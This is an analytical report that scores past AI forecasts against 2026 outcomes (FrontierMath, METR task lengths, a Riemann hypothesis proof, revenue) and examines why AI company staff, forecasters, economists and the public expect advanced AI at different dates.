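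Their next forecast was no better. In December 2024 researchers put the date at about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), but AI did the task less than two years later. Their date was 12 years after the same survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), compared with a gap of three years in 2023. The gap grew because researchers now expected HLMI sooner but expected this task, which HLMI includes, later.

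The third task is harder to judge. AI has produced proofs that leading journals would surely want to publish, but the task also requires AI to come up with the theorems, and to do so routinely. People posed the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. House wiring isn't expected until 2040, so the lack of a demonstration so far isn't evidence for or against the forecast.

### LEAP's forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began only in 2025, but several of its forecasts have already met events.

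| Question | Asked | Median expert | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 2025 | 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Happened in 2026 |
| Longest software task completed with 80% success | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
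| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Results published February 2026 | 2030 | About level in July 2026 |

When the survey on software tasks opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that AI models could complete with 80% success were 1.5 hours long. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected this to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months, which in effect extends METR's long-run trend. METR then published its result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which alone accounted for more than four-fifths of the growth that the experts had expected over eight months.

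The length of 3 hours 6 minutes is still below the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. But if it kept doubling every seven months from May, it would be about 6.7 hours at the end of December, roughly twice their forecast. Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, had forecast six hours and wrote in late October that this seemed on track.

The Millennium Prize question concerns seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Its terms are easier to meet than those of the 2023 survey because substantial help from AI is enough, so the Riemann proof clearly qualifies. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI had also released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, and that Alpöge and a colleague announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann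 proof.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its Prize* (2026) reports that the institute's president has not decided whether to award the prize, and that he told the BBC its rules date from before AI. The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if LEAP's organisers waited for all three conditions to be met, a paper published in 2027 could qualify in 2029, in time for the earlier of the two deadlines.

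Experts had disagreed widely on this question. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The first group's Brier penalty is at most 0.04, and the second group's is at least 0.49. Someone who had trusted an 81% forecaster and a 30% forecaster equally should now weight them 73% to 27%, in proportion to the chances they gave. The early date strengthens the case for the first forecaster, because anyone who gave 30% by 2040 presumably gave a much lower chance by 2026. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety advocate, as saying that other forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 a week before it came.

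Superforecasters predicted that AI would pull ahead of them on ForecastBench in 2028, while experts predicted 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds the July 2026 results more consistent with equality than with an AI lead. AI is therefore close to the milestone but may not have reached it, and the superforecasters' date will probably turn out to be closer than the experts'.

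These outcomes may make the panel look more cautious than it was. A forecast that AI will do something by 2030 can prove too cautious in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too bold until 2030 has passed. AI scores on FrontierMath have already passed the experts' forecast. Their forecast that self-driving cars will make up 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030 could be far too high, but it would not yet count as an error. The tournament's Olympiad question has the same bias, but its other three AI results do not, because those questions had fixed dates.

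### Which OECD scenario events resemble

The OECD's four scenarios describe 2030, so any match in 2026 is provisional. Software tasks allow the most direct comparison. The two faster scenarios imply that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take people eight or nine hours. Sarma and colleagues report that METR measured this task length at nearly five hours in December 2025, and the British government's scenarios give 12 hours for February 2026. In the OECD's "progress continues" scenario, AI would not reach 12 hours until about April 2027, so on this measure progress was about 14 months ahead.

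Progress in mathematics also suggests that AI is heading towards the "progress accelerates" scenario. But that scenario also requires AI to reach human level in social interaction, creativity, memory and judging its own reasoning, and to come close to it in robotics. Success in mathematics is weak evidence of progress in those areas. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A person also chose the approach for the Riemann proof, whereas AI in the top scenario would need much less direction.

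The scenario that best matches AI at the end of 2026 is probably "Digital-only AI", the variant of "progress continues" in which thinking improves but robots do not, with mathematics and programming well ahead even of that. The specialists the OECD interviewed were right that these two subjects would improve fastest, but their usual range, from "slows" to "continues", already looks too low for both.

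### Company leaders, experts and superforecasters compared

Todd compares the main groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies mostly expected it slightly too early. He suggests as a rule of thumb that what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

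Some of the largest errors were in revenue forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress published in April 2025, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion. On most other measures, progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

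Todd includes his own mistakes, such as giving AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. He also forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He blames his assumption that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall back halfway to the older trend. He also blames his habit of thinking about scores in percentage points, which made a rise from 2% to 4% seem trivial, when it was a doubling and the next few doublings would bring the score above 30%.

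His ranking agrees with the tournament, where experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the results AI achieved. But it does not hold for every question. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected faster progress on software tasks than its experts did, perhaps because the superforecasters had learned from their mistakes.

The praise for company leaders' forecasts needs more caution. Their statements are informal and usually give no probability or exact test, so whoever scores them has to decide which ones count and what would fulfil them. People who always expect fast progress will also do well in any period when progress is fast, whether or not they have better judgement. Todd's rule of thumb is no guide to long forecasts, because a delay of up to 12 months on a six-month forecast could mean that leaders are up to a year early, or that things take up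 to three times as long as they say. A milestone they expect in five years could therefore take up to six years on the first reading, or up to 15 on the second.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Checking fairly for errors in both directions is easier when all the questions close on the same date. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran such a survey for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of its 421 participants. Most were early in their careers, and half of all participants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

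| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
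| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Participants' forecasts were too high on two of the seven questions, too low on three and almost exactly right on two. Some of the starting values were soon out of date, because a new OpenAI model raised the score on FrontierMath to 24% and the score on software faults to 71.7%. This made those two tests easier to forecast for anyone who answered late. The starting value for revenue was also out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many participants assumed that revenue would grow threefold at most, which would have given $19 billion even from the true level of about $6.4 billion.

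Participants most clearly overestimated public concern about AI. Some expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems within a year, but this hardly happened. They underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, putting it at 30% before OpenAI did so.

Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that none has appeared. He finds adoption slightly ahead of forecasts, with AI assisting 5.7% of work at the end of 2025 when most of LEAP's panel had expected about 4%. That difference is too small to trust, because estimates of the starting share varied by more. His own forecast that leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may prove too high, though the actual figure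 would still fall within his stated range.

Older forecasts erred more towards optimism. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare, and for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. This compares forecasts with newer forecasts rather than with events, but the later respondents had seen six or seven more years of progress and judged the earlier forecasts too optimistic. Driving and surgery also require machines to work safely in the physical world, where AI's recent leap in mathematics offers little help.

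Earlier generations were also often wrong about general machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when it would arrive, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress, mostly on tests and revenue, after a longer history of overestimating it, mostly in predictions about machines that can do everything.

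### What short-range scores can show about 2050

Using recent errors to correct the long-range dates gives different answers depending on which questions are chosen. LEAP's experts thought AI would need about five and a half years to score 75% on FrontierMath, and it needed little more than one. Shrinking their 24-year wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the same proportion would move their date from 2050 to about 2031. But their forecasts of modest economic effects have needed no correction so far, and a reader who started from those would leave the date at 2050.

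Sarma and colleagues explain that no such correction is safe, because nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, and skill on precise questions about next year may not carry over to vague ones about the distant future. There is also no evidence on whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more over decades, so there is no sound basis for giving more weight to researchers or superforecasters.

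Two people can also agree about the next few years and disagree about what comes later. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take several decades. Much of their dispute is about how much test scores reveal about progress towards AGI, so both might forecast the same scores. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

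How much a result should change someone's mind depends on how differently the two views predicted it. Suppose a reader considers an early and a late date for AGI equally likely. If forecasters who expect an early date gave some test result a 60% chance and those who expect a late date gave it 50%, the result should raise the reader's confidence in the early date only from 50% to about 55%. If the forecasts had been 25% and 7.2%, like those of the experts and superforecasters for MMLU, that confidence should rise to about 78%. Short-range scores can therefore help a reader judge between long-range views, but only on questions where the two camps' forecasts clearly differ, which they don't on many tests.

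The tests also have weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues describe how developers optimise for popular tests and how test questions leak into training data. In one experiment, GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, a sign that it might have seen the questions before. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. These flaws may make forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress by more than they did, but leaked answers cannot explain how AI solved problems that nobody had solved before.

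Sarma and colleagues rate the available signals by how consistent and independent the evidence for each is. They give a high rating to growth in computing power, investment, and the general shift towards earlier AGI dates, and a low rating to particular dates and forecasts of economic impact. The high rating for the shift is open to question because forecasters read the same news and one another's work, so their forecasts may not be independent. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead forecasters to make the same mistakes.

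Forecasts can also affect whether they come true. The semiconductor industry used Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate, as a shared timetable, and companies worked to keep up with it. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon could likewise attract money and talent and bring it closer, or lead governments to slow development, which could make a forecast for 2050 wrong.

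The next large set of results from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about existential risk from those who don't. That test would be better evidence than any current score, but it would cover less than a third of the 28 years between the tournament and 2050.

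## Why different communities expect different things

Anthropic's employees, the heads of AI companies and a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project expect advanced AI sooner than almost any panel that outside researchers have surveyed.

In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff, and the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In a new sample of adults in September, the figure rose to 44%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

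The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, bases its dates on a model of how quickly AI takes over programming and AI research, then adjusts them by judgement. Its newest forecasts are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Company leaders usually give their dates in interviews and essays, without probabilities.

| Community | Exercise | Asked | Milestone | Central answer |
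|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Public statement | Early 2025 | AI is better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Public statement | Early 2025 | AI has all of people's complex abilities | 2030 to 2035 |
| AI Futures Project | Model and judgement | November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | 2027 |
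| Anthropic staff | Internal poll | August 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% say by 2030 |
| American adults | Morning Consult poll | August 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% say by 2030 |
| National security professionals | IST survey | April–July 2026 | AI has "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains" | 2032 |
| Published AI researchers | AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
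| Superforecasters | LEAP | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts from four fields | LEAP | April–May 2026 | Same as for superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Economists | Survey by Karger and colleagues | October 2025–February 2026 | "Rapid" progress by the end of 2030, with AI outcompeting any software engineer | 14% chance |

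Most of these rows describe different events, so the number of years between two dates does not measure how much two communities disagree. Anthropic's staff answered the same questions as the American adults, and LEAP's experts answered the same questions as its superforecasters, but no other groups shared questions. Six explanations for the differences are plausible, and some have much better evidence than others.

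### Different definitions

Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. AI Impacts randomly assigns questions to its respondents, and in December 2024 they predicted full automation of labor 56 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two definitions describe nearly the same thing. No similar experiment supports the other explanations.

The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 and the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050 also conflict less than they seem to, because they use different definitions. A company could automate its own research and still be years away from selling a system that outperforms strong professionals in every office job. *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar confusion among people who work on AI policy. Some of them use "AI" to mean very good language models, while others mean future systems that could do all human mental work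 unaided, so two people can both expect a great deal from AI and still want very different laws.

But the AI Futures Project also forecasts a broader milestone, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and puts the chance of this before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. LEAP's median expert forecasts imply about a 20% chance by 2039 of a milestone with a lower standard of performance. But LEAP also requires that the system be on sale within a cost limit and that most of the panel agree it qualifies, while the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Those conditions might explain several years of the difference, but the rest is real disagreement about AI.

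### Who is asked and who replies

Survey organisers can measure some of the effects of who takes part. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the other respondents. Pew Research Center (2025) found that male AI experts were more optimistic about AI than female ones, and in the Council on Foreign Relations' survey, opinion about who will be able to build frontier AI varied with age. A different mix of respondents in any of these surveys would have changed the headline result.

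The Anthropic survey allows a more direct test, because its two groups differ in obvious ways. Morning Consult recruited the adults from an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted the sample to match the population. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the analysts left those answers out, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report. Employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

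"Don't know" answers can't explain the gap over Nobel-level discoveries. Even if 21% of adults answered "don't know" to that question, and all of them would have said "by 2030" if pressed, the adults' figure would rise from 39% to 52% (0.79 × 39% + 21%), still far below 91%.

Occupation matters a little more. On average, Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their current work by 2030, while American workers, who are more likely to have manual or service jobs, expected 28%. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news report, gives 33% for Americans in computing, engineering and science, and 40% for those who also use AI regularly. Comparing Anthropic's staff with the Americans most like them therefore narrows the gap from 47 percentage points to 35.

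Selection could still explain much of the rest if people who expect fast progress are more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies. A single poll can't show whether employees held their expectations before they joined or formed them at work. Anthropic could find out by asking new staff about their expectations on their first day and again a year later.

### Access to unreleased systems

Staff at AI companies see models before the public does. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic's employees also have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers.

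The best evidence that access to internal data matters comes from outside researchers at METR, who studied Anthropic's data in the autumn of 2026. They estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the evidence was consistent with anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The data on Anthropic's internal models made it much harder to believe that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, which someone who looked only at released models could still argue.

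METR's report then changed other people's forecasts. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest among the AI Futures Project's authors, gave a 50% chance of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" (the project's milestone in the table) before 2029. By November all the project's authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

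However, access does not seem to explain the whole gap between Anthropic's staff and the public, because the staff rate today's AI only slightly more highly, if at all, on complex tasks. According to TecnoAndroid, about a quarter of each group thought that current AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But about 90% of the staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

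This objection is good but not decisive. Two groups can reach the same average for different reasons. The public might rely on headlines, for example, while the staff know where the models fail. Employees who try one unreleased model after another may also learn more about how fast AI is improving than about how good it is. Nobody has tested this, but a pollster could ask both groups how much AI had improved over the past year.

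Claims based on inside access are also hard for others to evaluate. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outside forecasters can read the conclusion that none is yet slowing progress but not the evidence for it.

### Incentives and professional culture

The value of companies that sell AI, such as Anthropic, depends on what people think AI will be able to do. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Incentives can also favour caution. *How I Approach AI Policy* suggests that in 2025 anyone who spoke seriously about far more capable systems risked becoming an outcast in much of polite society. Academics and officials who feared this might have given later dates for such systems in public than in private.

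These motives are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they change forecasts, and some of the results fit them badly. IT之家 reports that most of Anthropic's staff expected American unemployment to be above 12% in 2030, compared with 4.2% in 2026, which would be a strange way to promote a product. The AI Futures Project gives some of the earliest dates, yet its forecasters want the industry to pause or slow down. They might gain from alarming people, but they have no obvious reason to make AI companies look more valuable.

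In LEAP, computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry experts answered the same questions and gave very similar forecasts. This is the best evidence on how professional culture affects forecasts. The large gaps between professions in separate surveys therefore probably come more from how the organisers chose people and worded the questions than from professional culture.

The leading AI companies, whose employees are a small part of LEAP's panel, may still have a distinct culture. Field and colleagues found these employees less sceptical about explosive growth than academics were.

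### Current trends or historical base rates

Forecasters who extend the recent pace of AI progress predict early dates, while those who start from base rates (how often or how quickly something has happened in the past) usually predict late ones. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration described their disagreement over catastrophe in similar terms, and the cruxes each side found persuasive fitted its starting point.

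The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much an extrapolation depends on its inputs. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" would exist, meaning that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The simplest method in the update starts from how much AI already speeds up programmers at such companies. Kokotajlo estimated that they worked twice as fast with AI, a gain of 1 over working without it. Under this method, the gain keeps doubling at a constant rate until programmers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which at five months each add up to 21 months and give a date of May 2028.

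The second row below is Kokotajlo's own calculation. The others apply the same formula to other figures that the authors mention.

| Speed of programmers with AI, August 2026 | Time for the gain to double | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as fast (survey of Anthropic staff) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times (top of the range in a METR study) | 5 months | May 2029 |
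| 1.04 times (bottom of that range) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

METR considered its own range too low, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to join an experiment that might make them work without it. Anthropic's staff probably guessed too high. Even so, the four dates are only three years apart, because exponential growth soon makes up for a low starting point. The dates depend much more on whether the growth continues.

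The authors combined this method with extrapolations of revenue and of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Their median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland, if development went as fast as technically possible. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070, so even someone who works with this model every few months could take a delay of decades seriously.

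The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the November forecasts rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic. Several of the methods use estimates by its employees, so agreement between the methods would not reveal an error in those estimates.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objects to the choice of trend, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's adjustments) and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from how people measure a task's length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field might need only a tenth as long.

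A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. If task lengths doubled every four months both on benchmarks and in real work, real work would be 20 months behind. That would delay the early forecasts but not push them back to 2050. Naam's more important claim is that between June and October 2026, task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay is getting longer. If that continues, the early dates are badly wrong, though a few months of data from one company are limited evidence.

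The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and four months later it was November 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. By November they put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario, although in August their most aggressive model had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance. Naam also cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Spending cannot speed up for ever, so a forecast that attributes all of the acceleration to AI improving itself will be too early.

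Choosing a base rate is equally difficult. The economists saw a chart of past American growth beside their questions, and a chart that began before the Industrial Revolution might have made a large change in the growth rate look less strange. People who start with cautious forecasts can still change their minds. Between 2025 and 2026, LEAP's superforecasters, whose skill lies partly in using base rates, raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts did.

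Forecasters' written explanations show that they reason in these different ways, but can't show whether they reached a date through that reasoning or chose arguments to fit a date they already believed.

### How fast institutions adopt technology

People who agree about what AI will be able to do may still disagree about how soon people will use it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that transformative economic effects will take decades, because invention, product development and adoption happen at different speeds.

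Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, defend a similar position after another year and a half of rapid progress. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think AI's effects will depend less on its capabilities than on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They don't consider such delays permanent, and want researchers to ask how to speed up drug testing.

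The opposing view is that superintelligence would easily overcome these obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this view to many heads of AI companies, and complain that it often ignores organisations, regulation and society. A more modest version is easier to defend. Much of the work of adopting a technology is connecting it to old software, reorganising records and teaching staff to use it. Unlike electric motors, AI agents can do some of this work themselves. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, so at least some businesses can adopt AI very quickly.

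Evidence from Anthropic supports both sides. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. But human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents. This shows how AI might speed its own adoption, but also that a new bottleneck can appear even in a company that organises its work around AI.

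Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. Ordinary offices would then reach the same position by early 2028 if they follow the same path. A hospital with old computer systems and strict rules on patient records may not follow it.

Adoption can't explain the gap over Nobel-level discoveries, because the pollsters asked only what would be technically possible, but it is more relevant to the gap over economic growth. Sacher and colleagues entered each person's answers into an economic model. The model's figure for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the median adult and 17.1% for the median Anthropic employee. Park reports that beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this difference. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the other adults said it cut the time for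 a suitable task by at least three-quarters.

Karger and colleagues' variance decomposition also suggested that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI, and less about its rate of progress. But nobody in the Anthropic survey forecast growth of 17.1%. The figure depends on the company's model, which produces high growth even from the general public's answers. The economists expected growth of only 3.3% a year up to 2029 if AI progressed rapidly.

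In the survey, both Anthropic staff and members of the public who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong in the two groups. The groups therefore seem to have similar ideas about how automation affects jobs, but they disagree about how much automation is coming.

### A doubt about methods taken for a date

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some commentators took this to mean that most researchers thought AGI was far away.

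The question was about one method, and respondents could doubt it but still expect a better one soon. Both invented researchers below would answer "unlikely". The two routes are mutually exclusive, so their chances can be added together.

| | Scaling current methods produces AGI by 2040 | New methods produce AGI by 2040 | Total chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| H | 20% | 5% | 25% |

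G expects AGI before 2040 and H does not. The AAAI result can't show which of them is more typical, but the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gives some indication. AI Impacts recruits from six venues, including AAAI's conference, so the two surveys drew on overlapping communities. AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. If most of them shared the doubts about scaling, many must have expected new methods within about 20 years.

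"Current approaches" is also vague. Since 2025, developers have relied much more on training that rewards a model for reasoning its way to a correct answer. Respondents might disagree about whether this is a scaled-up version of what existed or the new method that was missing. The AI-written mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore don't show whether the 76% were right. AAAI could have prevented most of the confusion by also asking respondents when they thought the chance of AGI, by any method, would reach 50%.

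### Whom governments hear

Officials seldom consult a representative sample of experts. Most of the outside experts at the OECD's 2022 workshop were already concerned about AI's long-term risks, and about a fifth of the people the British government thanked for helping with its first AI scenarios worked at Google DeepMind. These lists of participants don't show whose advice changed a policy.

Several factors probably explain why one community gets more attention than another. AI companies control information that governments want, and METR could study Anthropic's internal progress only because the company gave it access. Organisations that worry about AI support some of the research, including the adversarial collaboration and the survey of national security professionals. A minister will also remember "2027" more easily than LEAP's conditional date of 2050.

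Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, complains that exciting promises often get more attention than careful arguments about what scientists still have to solve. *How I Approach AI Policy* describes the opposite problem, in which discussing future systems seriously damages people's reputations. Both are opinion pieces, and each may be right about a different community. A researcher could get better evidence by listing the witnesses at legislative hearings on AI and comparing the dates they give with those of wider panels.

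Departments also tend to consult the experts they already know. A defence ministry that asks security professionals will hear that human-level AI is likely by 2032. A finance ministry that asks economists will hear that even rapid progress would raise growth to only about 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The two ministries could then make incompatible plans for the same country, even if both understood their advisers correctly.
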